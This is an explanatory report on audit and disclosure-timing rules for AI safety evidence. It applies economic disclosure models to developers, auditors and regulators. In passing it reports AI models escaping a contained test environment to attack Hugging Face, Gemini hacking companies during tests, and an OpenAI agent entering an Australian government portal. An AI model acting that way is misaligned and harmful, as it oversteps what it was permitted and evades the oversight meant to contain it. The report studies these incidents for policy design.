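# Audit and disclosure-timing rules for AI safety evidence when developers and auditors act strategically

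## What audit and disclosure-timing rules are meant to bring out

Companies that build advanced AI systems test whether a model will do dangerous things, such as help someone make a weapon, break into computers, or evade its developer's controls. The testers learn the results first, an outside auditor may learn them next, and a public regulator usually learns them last. Audit and disclosure-timing rules are the laws, contracts and published commitments that determine who must look for evidence of such behaviour, who must check it, and how soon it must reach someone with the power to act on it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws for the most capable ("frontier") models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

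Such rules are hard to write because nearly everyone who handles the evidence can gain something by withholding it for a while. They can do this without lying, by waiting for another test, legal review, or the launch.

### The parties and what they gain from waiting

Developers have most of the knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, starts from the premise that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and public bodies then verify what the companies tell them. By delaying disclosure, a developer's managers mainly protect the release date and the revenue that depends on it. They also gain time to repair the fault, so that they can report the problem and the solution together. Some of their reasons for delay are good, since a single alarming test result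 may be a fluke and publishing an unpatched weakness helps attackers.

Managers and staff may want different things. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had earlier emailed top executives with concerns about poor monitoring of new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. This account relies on messages the newspaper saw and on workers who spoke without authorisation. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several signs of the behaviour in the weeks before the attack. A rule against concealment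 would not address the signs that OpenAI missed, because it only covers warnings that someone has read.

An internal compliance team usually sits between the testers and the outside world, checking the company's work against the law and company policy. The team is an intermediary, meaning anyone who receives evidence and decides whether to pass it on. Its members see what the testers send them, and they work for the people whose launch they might delay. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet deployment timelines.

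The outside auditor is also an intermediary, but with less information. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean only rigorous third-party checking based on deep access to non-public information, and they found that, as of December 2025, frontier AI did not yet have audits in this full sense. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They depended on the developer's goodwill for anything more, and sometimes for funding, and the developer had a large say over the timing, scope and publication of the results. An evaluator that reports its findings quickly and publicly may not be invited back. But an auditor that misses a disaster loses its reputation, so it can have reasons both to speak up and to hold back.

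Using an outside evaluator does not guarantee that a developer will disclose problems unprompted. In a case from May 2026, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests run by Irregular, an outside firm. Google disclosed the hacks after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Evaluators typically work under confidential contracts, so when one says nothing, the public cannot tell whether it chose to stay silent or was contractually required to.

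The regulator (here, any public body that can restrict a model or punish its maker) knows what others tell it, what it reads in the press and what it can compel others to disclose. California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and then served a subpoena to get more detail about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). A regulator wants evidence early in principle, but in practice officials who receive a report have to respond to it, and their response may turn out to be wrong.

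Buhai (2025), in *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks*, a theoretical model whose suggested applications include AI release and audit networks, puts these interests into one formula. Let $X$ be the truth (say, how dangerous a model is) and $y$ the regulator's decision (how tightly to restrict it). The regulator wants $y$ to equal $X$ and loses $(y-X)^2$ by missing. Every other party $i$ receives, at each moment,

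$$-\alpha_i\,(y - X - b_i)^2 + \beta_i\, g_i(R_i).$$

The party's bias, $b_i$, is how far and in which direction it wants to move the decision from what the facts justify. If the danger is 6 on a ten-point scale and the developer's bias is −2, the developer wants restrictions set at 4. $R_i$ is the party's public reputation, and $g_i$ rises with it. The party's reputational stake, $\beta_i$, measures how much it cares about its reputation, and the weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much it cares about the decision.

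The formula is useful because it separates two aims a rule can have, offsetting a party's bias and raising its reputational stake. But Buhai assumes that everyone's bias is fixed and publicly known, whereas a real regulator has to guess how far a paid auditor leans towards its client. The model also assumes that the decision maker cares only about accuracy, which isn't true of most public offices.

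### Hard evidence and mere claims

Hard evidence is evidence whose content others can check once they see it. Its holder can hide or delay it but cannot falsify it. Buhai's examples are audited accounts, certified test results and formal inspection reports. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026), another theoretical paper, adds that audit reports and digital forensic logs often carry dates that outsiders can verify. Economists call the opposite cheap talk, meaning a statement that its author could have made whether or not it was true.

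A timing rule can accomplish more with hard evidence than with a mere claim. Someone holding hard evidence can manipulate it only by suppressing or delaying it, so a rule that gets the document released is enough. A claim may be false even if it is reported promptly, so somebody still has to investigate.

Safety evidence comes in four main kinds, and most of it is a mixture.

| Kind | What an outsider can check | What remains a claim |
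|---|---|---|
| Test result | Logged inputs and outputs, model version, date; anyone with access can rerun the test | That the test was a good one, and that the developer ran no others |
| Incident record | System logs of what the model reached, and when | Why it happened, and whether the logs cover all of it |
| Audit finding | What the auditor saw, signed and dated | The overall verdict, and anything beyond the auditor's access |
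| Risk assessment | That the document exists, and its date | The judgement of how likely and how bad the harm is |

A risk assessment is thus the softest of the four, although it often looks the most official. A document can also be hard evidence of one thing but not of another. The OpenAI employees' emails are good proof that somebody warned the executives, but not that the models were dangerous.

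Even a test log counts as hard evidence only if someone keeps it in a form that nobody can quietly edit. If a developer controls the sole copy, it can change the log, and the economic results about hard evidence no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely lets a reader judge whether a developer "softened or withheld" its negative findings. Good record-keeping addresses the softening, while timing rules are meant to address the withholding.

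### What lateness costs

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on September 10, according to *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that the company had taken too long. The direct damage looks small, because the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information.

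The greater harm was to decisions people made during the delay. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, in July, within those 84 days. Anyone in Canberra deciding then whether to use or restrict it did not know that an agent from the same company had entered a government system, and the disclosure in September came too late to inform that decision.

How much of the 84 days counts as withholding depends on when OpenAI's staff learned of the breach, which may have been long after it happened. Some of the delay was also on the government's side. Albanese went public about two weeks after OpenAI's notice, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported delays in Canberra, citing emails and texts.

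OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns before launch. The delay suggests that developers do not always put a launch ahead of safety concerns, though OpenAI was acting on internal evidence that no outsider had to extract.

Late evidence also describes a system that may no longer exist. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Kolb and Zhou model this as a state that switches at random between good and bad. A finding then shifts the regulator's estimate away from its long-run average by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the finding's age. If the two switching rates added up to 5 percent a day (a figure chosen only for illustration), half of the shift would be gone after 14 days,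 and less than 2 percent would remain after 84 days. The old finding may still help to assign blame, but it is nearly useless for deciding what to do about the model now in service.

### Producing evidence, auditing it, disclosing it

A law can require a developer to produce evidence by running tests or writing assessments, to have that evidence audited, or to disclose it to someone by a certain date. Imposing one of these duties does not impose the others, though people often speak as if it did.

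Audit and disclosure-timing rules are meant to get developers to produce safety evidence as well as disclose it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's framework promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. The published documents for three later releases contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and it had published evaluations under a different framework, which the watchdog says does not assess loss of control. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI never assigned the tiers or assigned them and kept them private. A disclosure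 deadline would help only in the second case. A duty to disclose without a duty to test also gives developers a reason not to run tests.

An audit duty leaves a different gap, because the findings may not reach the regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose that full audit reports go to the company's board and executives, and to regulators "in some cases", while the public gets a summary. A developer could undergo a thorough audit, with every finding correct, and the regulator could still have received nothing by the day of release.

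A disclosure deadline covers only the events that the rule names. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", as the statute defines them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported California's position that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

### Reporting deadlines and disclosure clocks

A reporting deadline is the longest time the law allows between a triggering event and a report. Often only the developer knows that the event has occurred, so an outsider who hears nothing cannot tell whether no event has occurred, the developer still has time to report one, or the developer has broken the law by not reporting it.

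In the economic models, a disclosure clock determines when a party can release evidence. In Buhai's model, each party gets opportunities at random moments, and everyone can observe the average rate at which they come. At a rate of 0.2 a day, an opportunity comes every five days on average, and the chance of ten days without one is $e^{-0.2 \times 10}$, or about 14 percent. So if the regulator suspects that a party is holding a finding, ten days of silence are hard to attribute to a lack of opportunities. The party can also publicly set its rate to zero. During this announced pause, its silence carries no information because it has no opportunity to release evidence.

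The clock is most like an everyday published reporting calendar, which is roughly how Buhai interprets it. It only changes what others may infer when a party stays silent, and doesn't force anyone to disclose. A legal deadline does require disclosure, with a penalty for missing it, but gives outsiders little information until someone discovers a breach. A developer could meet every legal deadline without publishing a calendar, or keep to a weekly calendar in a country with no reporting law.

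### A finding on its way to the regulator

Consider an invented case, with numbers chosen for easy counting.

- Day 0: a test suggests that a new model evades its safeguards.
- Day 4: staff have reason to believe the result.
- Day 10: staff confirm it.
- Day 20: the developer plans to release the model.

An outside auditor can question the model much as a customer would and read whatever documents the developer hands over, but it cannot see the internal test logs. It might find the same evasion on its own, but it cannot know that the developer saw it on day 0. The regulator knows about neither the evasion nor the developer's discovery of it.

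The log from day 0 is hard evidence, but only of a single test. The beliefs staff hold on day 4 exist mostly in their heads and perhaps in a few messages. By day 10 they have a result that someone else could reproduce, and ten days remain. If the regulator's officials take a week to read a report and respond, the finding has to reach them by day 13.

There was a reasonable excuse for each delay. Until day 4 there was only one test, until day 10 the staff were checking, and after that the engineers were working on a fix. The question is whether deadlines and audit arrangements can still get the finding to the regulator before day 20.

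## Working out why a developer would hold evidence back

In the simplest economic model of hard evidence, a developer that confirmed a dangerous result ten days before launch would report it even if no rule set a deadline, because outsiders would take its silence as a sign of something worse. Real developers do stay silent, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail for them, and the right rule depends on which one. For example, a register of tests does little to get a developer to disclose if it fears helping its rivals, and a duty to disclose can lead a developer to avoid testing if it is free to do so.

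### Why silence should look bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing, or something vague like "at least six", but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude the box is empty. So the seller does best by stating the true number.

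Economists call this process unraveling. Kolb and Zhou trace it to Grossman, earlier work by Grossman and Oliver Hart, and a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom. It works the same way for safety tests. Suppose a test gives a model a score between 0 (dangerous) and 1 (safe), with every score equally likely, and the regulator treats each developer according to the score it expects that developer's model to have.

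1. If the regulator took silence to mean an average score of 0.5, every developer with a score above 0.5 would publish.
2. The developers still silent would then average 0.25. Once the regulator realised this, everyone above 0.25 would publish.
3. The rest would average 0.125, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 had no reason to publish.

A developer with a score of 0.1 has nothing to boast about, but it publishes anyway to avoid being taken for a 0.

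Grossman asked whether the law needs to require disclosure as well as ban lies. It doesn't in this setting, but the setting assumes that the seller already has the information, that buyers know the seller has it, that showing and checking the evidence costs nothing, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

People often fail to conclude that withheld information is unfavourable. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory game in which Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise, and how much they withheld depended strongly on their stated beliefs about the players on the other side. A regulator can do better than a player in a laboratory because it can announce in advance that it will treat a missing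 result as a bad one, but this is fair only if it knows that a result exists.

### When outsiders do not know whether there is any evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Dye's answer was that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the mathematics of this argument.

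For the safety scores, let $p$ be the probability that a developer has a test result, and suppose that developers publish only scores above some cutoff $x$. Two groups are then silent. Developers with no result make up a share $1-p$ of all developers and would score 0.5 on average. Developers hiding a result make up a share $px$ and average $x/2$. The average score behind silence is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + px\cdot\tfrac{x}{2}}{(1-p)+px}.$$

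A developer whose score is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so this average has to equal $x$. Multiplying out gives $px^2 + 2(1-p)x - (1-p) = 0$, and the positive solution is

$$x = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}-(1-p)}{p}.$$

| Probability that the developer has a result ($p$) | Scores it withholds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.49 |
| 0.5 | below 0.41 |
| 0.9 | below 0.24 |
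| 0.99 | below 0.09 |

Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the withheld range from the bottom 41 percent of scores to the bottom 24 percent. Even when outsiders are 99 percent sure that a result exists, a developer can still get away with hiding the worst 9 percent, which are the results a regulator most needs.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, rearrange Jung and Kwon's condition in a way that shows who pays for this. With uniform scores it becomes

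$$(1-p)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-x\right) = p\,\frac{x^2}{2}.$$

The left side is what developers with no result lose because outsiders mark them down from 0.5 to $x$. The right side is what developers with bad results gain by hiding among them. At $p = 0.9$, outsiders treat a developer that really has no result as if its result were 0.24, so it would benefit from a way to prove that it has none.

A public register records that a piece of evidence exists, when it was made and who holds it, while the content stays sealed. Suppose half of all developers have a result and nobody outside knows which half, so $p$ is 0.5 for everyone. The law then requires developers to register each test before running it. If nine in ten registered tests yield a usable result, $p$ rises to 0.9 for a developer with an entry, which now does better by disclosing scores between 0.24 and 0.41 than by hiding them. A developer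 with no entry is again treated as average. A duty to register tests therefore raises $p$ for developers likely to have a result, without forcing anyone to publish one. It fails if developers can run trials in secret and register only the tests they expect to pass, so it needs a penalty for unregistered tests.

The register also has to cover whole series of tests. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang (2019) studied hedge funds that trade their own money before taking in outside investors. The manager can show investors the recent returns and leave out the earlier ones. Investors don't know when trading began, so they can't tell whether even a long record is complete. A developer can do the same by testing twenty versions of a safeguard and publishing only the last five runs. In Jiang's model, managers sometimes include early losses that they could have cut, so a few unflattering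 results in a safety report are weak evidence that it is complete. An entry made when the series begins would show whether earlier runs had been left out.

Current company policies leave $p$ low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Scores for the transparency of evaluation results ranged from 0 to 77 percent, with Anthropic highest. But all 12 scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. When no outside report appears, the public can't tell whether anyone wrote one.

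Jung and Kwon's analysis suggests that if investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared, the managers had probably been withholding it. They had reason to hide a mediocre result while investors took silence to mean an average one, but to publish it once investors suspected something much worse. So if a developer responds to a leak by releasing a fairly reassuring test from two months earlier, a regulator should ask what else it has withheld. In Dye's model, though, managers decide only once whether to disclose, and a developer that can choose when to disclose may delay.

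### When disclosure is costly

A developer may stay silent even when everyone knows it has a result. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a fixed cost of disclosure, such as the harm from letting competitors see the information. Let $k$ be this cost, measured on the same scale as the scores. A developer at the cutoff $x$ gets $x-k$ by publishing and $x/2$, the average score below the cutoff, by staying silent. These are equal when $x = 2k$, so a cost of 0.1 is enough to keep the worst 20 percent of results hidden. A register would not change this result, because $p$ is already 1.

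The model assumes that readers understand a report perfectly. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, let readers misread it at random. A firm near the cutoff may be mistaken for a better one, which makes publishing more attractive, and when disclosure costs little, all firms disclose. With larger costs, their model usually has two equilibria (patterns of behaviour that no party gains by abandoning alone). In the equilibrium with more disclosure, a higher cost can increase disclosure further. Bertomeu and colleagues offer this as a reason why measured costs aren't consistently related to how much firms disclose. AI safety reports are technical and easy to misread, so a regulator that lowers the cost of disclosure shouldn't count on a proportionate increase.

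Disclosing safety evidence about AI can do real harm. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) covers models that companies use in-house, often before release. It warns that describing particular safeguards, and how a company stress-tests them, could expose weaknesses to attackers, and that reporting a jump in the computing power devoted to internal AI research could prompt competitors to race. It also says developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. This last reason differs from the others because the only drawback is that outsiders would learn the bad news, which is the purpose of disclosure.

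A rule on redactions can try to separate legitimate reasons for withholding evidence from a wish to hide bad results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside evaluators working inside AI companies, discusses limits similar to those proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but it could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. The exemption for commercially sensitive material is the weak point, because a finding that threatens a launch is nearly always commercially sensitive too. Someone other than the developer would have to decide whether a finding counts as commercially sensitive or merely unfavourable.

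### When a warning speeds up a rival

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model while helping defenders patch the vulnerabilities. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had built a model that could find them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

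Ding (2026) models this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. A laboratory privately knows whether it has hard evidence of a dangerous capability and whether its research is well advanced. If it has the evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves only the danger, and defenders respond with patches. A rival then keeps to its schedule or speeds up. Proof of the danger makes speeding up less attractive, because the rival would suffer in an accident too. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the warning also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, which gives the rival a reason to try to catch up.

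Let $q$ be the share of advanced laboratories among those that hold such evidence, and let $u$ be how sure the rival must be that the laboratory is advanced before speeding up pays. If $q \le u$, warnings never provoke the rival. If $q > u$, it speeds up after a warning with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{b}{b^\dagger}\right), \qquad b^\dagger = K_H + \frac{(1-q)\,u\,(K_H-K_L)}{q-u}.$$

Here $b$ is what the laboratory gains from warning, including its own benefit from the patches and any outside reward. $K_H$ and $K_L$ are what an advanced and a less advanced laboratory lose when the rival speeds up. $K_H$ is larger because an advanced laboratory has a lead to lose, so advanced laboratories withhold more. When $b$ is below $b^\dagger$, the rival speeds up only some of the time. If it always did, too many advanced laboratories would withhold their warnings, most of the remaining warnings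 would come from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would no longer gain from speeding up.

Ding gives an example with the invented values $q = 0.7$, $u = 0.6$, $K_H = 3$ and $K_L = 1$, which make $b^\dagger = 6.6$. Each laboratory also draws a random reporting cost between 0 and 12. When $b$ is 4 and the reporting cost is 3, a less advanced laboratory issues a warning, but an advanced one with identical evidence stays silent.

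| | $b = 4$, public warnings only | $b = 7$, public warnings only | $b = 4$, confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report their evidence | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report their evidence | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

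Rewarding laboratories for public warnings thus brings out more evidence but can make an accident more likely. In the example, risk is lowest when $b$ is about 2.5, and above 4.95 the warnings do more harm than good. An observer who studied only the warnings would miss this, because advanced laboratories issue about 60 percent of them in all three columns. Ding proves that warnings issued without an outside reward always make an accident less likely, because a laboratory whose only gain is a lower risk of accident will not issue a warning that raises the risk.

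The confidential channel helps more than any reward. It lets the laboratory tell defenders without the rival noticing, although in the example it reaches fewer defenders, and each report reduces the risk only two-thirds as much as a public warning. Some advanced laboratories switch to it. The rival then has less reason to pursue public warnings, so laboratories of both kinds report more.

With the same numbers, a law that forced every laboratory with evidence to publish it would raise accident risk by 0.2 percentage points, because 70 percent of the warnings would come from advanced laboratories and the rival would always speed up. A law that required the same reports through the confidential channel would lower risk by 0.4 points if nothing leaked. Risk in the example starts at 3.6 percent, so neither effect is trivial. Ding also recommends that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold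 confidential, mandatory logs of evaluations, because no one can tell from the published warnings what laboratories have withheld.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real laboratories. In the model, the laboratory has a single rival, which can still overtake it. News of progress would instead discourage a rival that couldn't catch up. Anthropic's announcement also included benchmark results, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone. Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The best evidence that laboratories react to this kind of news comes from mathematics. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

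In medical devices, rivals reacted the other way. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17 percent after the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption in 2019 and released 6 million previously undisclosed reports of adverse events. The fall occurred mainly because firms responded to what they learned about competitors' products. Reports that a device injures patients suggest that the product line is a poor investment, whereas a report that a model can break into computers suggests that the model is powerful. The danger of provoking a race is therefore greatest for findings about what a model can do. A finding that a monitoring system failed reveals little about the developer's lead, so the developer has a weaker excuse for withholding it.

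### When the developer prefers not to test

The discussion so far assumes that the evidence exists. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, let the seller decide whether to test and found, paradoxically, that a seller will forgo testing and disclosure only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, outsiders suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so it tests and publishes to clear itself. When the law requires sellers to disclose what they find, and they obey, outsiders can infer that a silent seller hasn't tested and have no reason to think badly of it.

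In the safety-score example, a duty to disclose can remove the developer's reason to test. Suppose that a test costs 0.05 and that outsiders treat a silent developer as if it had scored 0.5. If disclosure is voluntary, the developer can publish only scores above 0.5. Outsiders then treat it as a 0.625 on average, so it gains 0.125 from a test that costs 0.05. If it must publish every score, outsiders treat it as a 0.5 on average, the same as if it hadn't tested, so it pays 0.05 for no gain.

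Polinsky and Shavell, in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe a trade-off that arises when firms don't have to pay for the harm their products cause. Mandatory disclosure is better for the information firms already have, but firms gather more information when disclosure is voluntary because they can withhold unfavorable results.

Less testing is not always harmful. Steven Shavell found in a 1994 paper that mandatory disclosure gives sellers exactly the right incentive to investigate, while voluntary disclosure does not. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that this result holds only if the seller knows no more than the buyer before investigating, and that owners often do know more. AI developers clearly do too. Their staff have used the model for months and have a fair idea of where it might fail, so the tests a developer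 most wants to avoid are likely to be the ones that would find a problem.

The same objection applies to registers. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) compares a company that tests in private with one whose tests the regulator can see. Both the company and the regulator want dangerous products withdrawn, but the regulator requires a higher probability that the product is safe. In the model, testing is free and can reveal at any moment whether the product is safe. The longer testing continues without a result, the less safe the product looks.

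For example, a model might seem 90 percent likely to be safe 20 days before a decision by a regulator that requires 80 percent. Tests might reveal the truth at a rate of 0.2 a day if the model is safe and 0.1 a day if it is dangerous (rates chosen for illustration). If the tests reveal nothing, the estimate drops to 80 percent after about eight days. When the tests are visible, the regulator will allow the model if the developer stops then, but will withdraw it if the developer goes on and still finds nothing. By Herresthal's formula, a developer that would accept a 27 percent chance of safety or less stops on day 8, while a more careful one keeps going. If the tests were private, even the reckless developer would test for all 20 days, and it would withdraw the model if it found proof of danger.

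Registers therefore improve decisions when the developer's standards are fairly close to the regulator's, but can make both parties worse off when their standards are far apart. This is a problem for rule design, because a register might discourage testing by the developers that cause the most worry.

The regulator can respond by requiring the tests as well. A developer that must complete a 20-day programme, fixed before the first run, can't stop on day 8, so the regulator gets all the evidence without having to trust the developer. Matthews and Postlewaite end by discussing mandatory testing laws for the same reason. An outside audit can also work if the auditor, rather than the developer, decides what to examine.

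Such a mandate has to be enforceable. Herresthal notes that drug companies often fail to carry out the studies regulators request after approving a drug, or don't release all the findings. A critic quoted in the paper complained that the regulator's only sanction was to take the drug off the market, which would often hurt patients. A regulator whose only power is to ban a widely used AI model would have the same problem, so it needs smaller penalties it can use in practice.

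The mandate must also specify what counts as a test. *Test Design*, by Peter DeMarzo, Ilan Kremer and Andrzej Skrzypacz, shows that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to settle on simple pass/fail certificates, and that a planner could get more information into the market by raising the standard for passing. A law that only required developers to "test for loss of control" would encourage them to choose an easy test and publish the passing result.

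### Finding the cause and the remedy

A developer may have more than one reason to withhold evidence, and a remedy for one can make another problem worse if a regulator applies it alone. For instance, a register may discourage testing if tests are not required, and required tests without a confidential channel may give rivals news that makes them speed up.

| Cause of silence | Signs of it | Remedy |
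|---|---|---|
| Outsiders don't know whether a result exists | Old, fairly reassuring results appear after a leak | Register every test before it starts |
| Outsiders read silence too kindly | Known results stay unpublished and nobody reacts | Announce that the regulator will treat a missing result as a bad one |
| Disclosure would expose weaknesses or spur rivals | The developer will show the regulator what it won't publish | Require confidential reports to the regulator and to those who can fix the fault, with limits on redaction |
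| The developer would rather not know | Tests stop early or skip an obvious danger | Require tests or audits, with the plan and passing standard fixed in advance |

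## Predicting when evidence comes out, and requiring that it be dated

A developer with a bad test result can keep reconsidering whether to publish it. Waiting may benefit the developer even if it plans to publish eventually, because outside news may make publishing unnecessary and the result will look less damaging once it is old. Economists have worked out when firms should release evidence under these conditions. Some of their predictions change if the evidence carries a timestamp, a verifiable date of when it was produced.

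### Why waiting pays

A developer can't take back a disclosure. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models a firm under this constraint. The firm may learn something at a random time, investors don't know whether it has, and public news that also bears on the firm arrives later. If the firm publishes before that news, it gives up the chance that the news will leave its share price higher than its own information would. Economists call this chance a real option, and it has value as long as the firm stays silent.

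Suppose a developer's model has a safety score of 0.45, and outsiders assume a score of 0.41 when a developer publishes nothing. If no other news were coming, the developer would publish its score and gain 0.04. But in ten days a government institute will publish a study of similar models, which is equally likely to be reassuring or alarming. Outsiders will then assume that a silent developer's model scores 0.55 if the study is reassuring, or 0.27 if it is alarming. Outsiders who have seen a developer's own score ignore the study.

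By waiting, the developer loses 0.04 a day for ten days. Afterwards it stays silent if the study was reassuring, which leaves it 0.10 better off than publishing, and publishes its 0.45 if the study was alarming. The expected gain is 0.05 a day, so the wait has paid for itself eight days after the study comes out. (The numbers are invented, and in the full model outsiders allow for this waiting when they interpret silence.)

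Acharya's summary of the paper describes a possible "information blackout" before public news, when firms volunteer nothing. Sufficiently bad public news then triggers immediate disclosures, while good news slows them. Bad announcements therefore cluster and good ones don't, which fits earlier findings that earnings warnings cluster within an industry. In the model, this clustering happens only if firms could have disclosed before the public news arrived.

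A regulator should therefore expect developers to disclose less before any big outside evaluation, including its own. Announcing a study months ahead may give them a reason to withhold what they already know.

Developers may also wait for one another. In *American Disclosure Options*, Back, Carlin and colleagues model firms whose values are correlated. Each firm delays disclosure in the hope that especially good news from another will raise its own price. When one firm publishes only moderately good news, others follow, presumably because they now have less to gain by waiting. Back and colleagues report signs of this behaviour in the timing of earnings announcements.

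Waiting can even make outsiders read the same result more favourably. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Not Only What but Also When*, showed that investors interpret later disclosures more favourably, even though the time at which a manager learns something is unrelated to the firm's value. This is surprising because a manager who discloses early seems to have less to hide.

The result depends on the developer having a second piece of evidence it could hide. Suppose a developer may have two test results, one on cyberattacks and one on evading controls, and outsiders can't see when it got either. In month 2 it publishes only the cyberattack score. Suppose also that in month 1 it would have published any single score above 0.3, and that in month 2 it would add the evasion score only if that were above 0.4, which is the value outsiders expect for an evasion score they haven't seen.

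The developer may have received the cyberattack score only in month 2. In that case, it can't have been withholding an evasion score of 0.35 since month 1, because it would have published that score then. If it had published the cyberattack score in month 1, it could have been hiding a 0.35 all along. A 0.35 is worse than the 0.4 outsiders expect, so ruling it out raises their estimate. It also makes it more likely that the late publisher has no evasion score at all, because there are fewer cases in which it could be hiding one.

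In Guttman and colleagues' 2012 draft, a manager with one passable result has two reasons to wait. A better result may arrive, which the manager could publish while withholding the first. Even if none does, investors will interpret the first result more favorably if it is published later. Managers who care more about the near-term share price, for instance because they will soon issue shares, disclose more in the first period.

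That only concerns results good enough to publish. Swedroe's *More On The Bad News Delay* reports research by Boehme, Fotak and May, which found that firms delayed disclosing bad surprises so that they could raise capital on terms that didn't yet reflect them. A regulator should probably expect developers that are raising money to publish decent results before the funding round and poor ones after the money has arrived.

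The charitable reading of late results also depends on outsiders not knowing when the developer got them. If the cyberattack score were dated month 1, outsiders would know the developer had held it for a month and would no longer have reason to read the delay charitably.

### Evidence that managers sit on bad news

Researchers can rarely observe when a manager learned something, so Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, used share prices to test whether managers delay bad news. If managers let bad news accumulate to some threshold but leak good news as it arrives, investors will already know most of what is in a good announcement, but a bad one will release a backlog. Prices should therefore fall further on bad announcements than they rise on good ones. The researchers found this pattern and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

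*The Effect of News*, a review of the paper, reports that Kothari and colleagues compared abnormal returns (price movements beyond those normally expected) around dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, and ruled out four competing explanations. The gap between bad and good announcements narrowed after Regulation Fair Disclosure, the US rule that stops companies from telling favoured investors first.

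The gap between price reactions to good and bad news could have narrowed even if the disclosure rule didn't bring bad news out sooner. The rule acts directly on leaks, and if companies leaked less good news, good announcements would have moved prices more. The method also measures price movements rather than days, so a regulator can't use it to determine how long managers wait.

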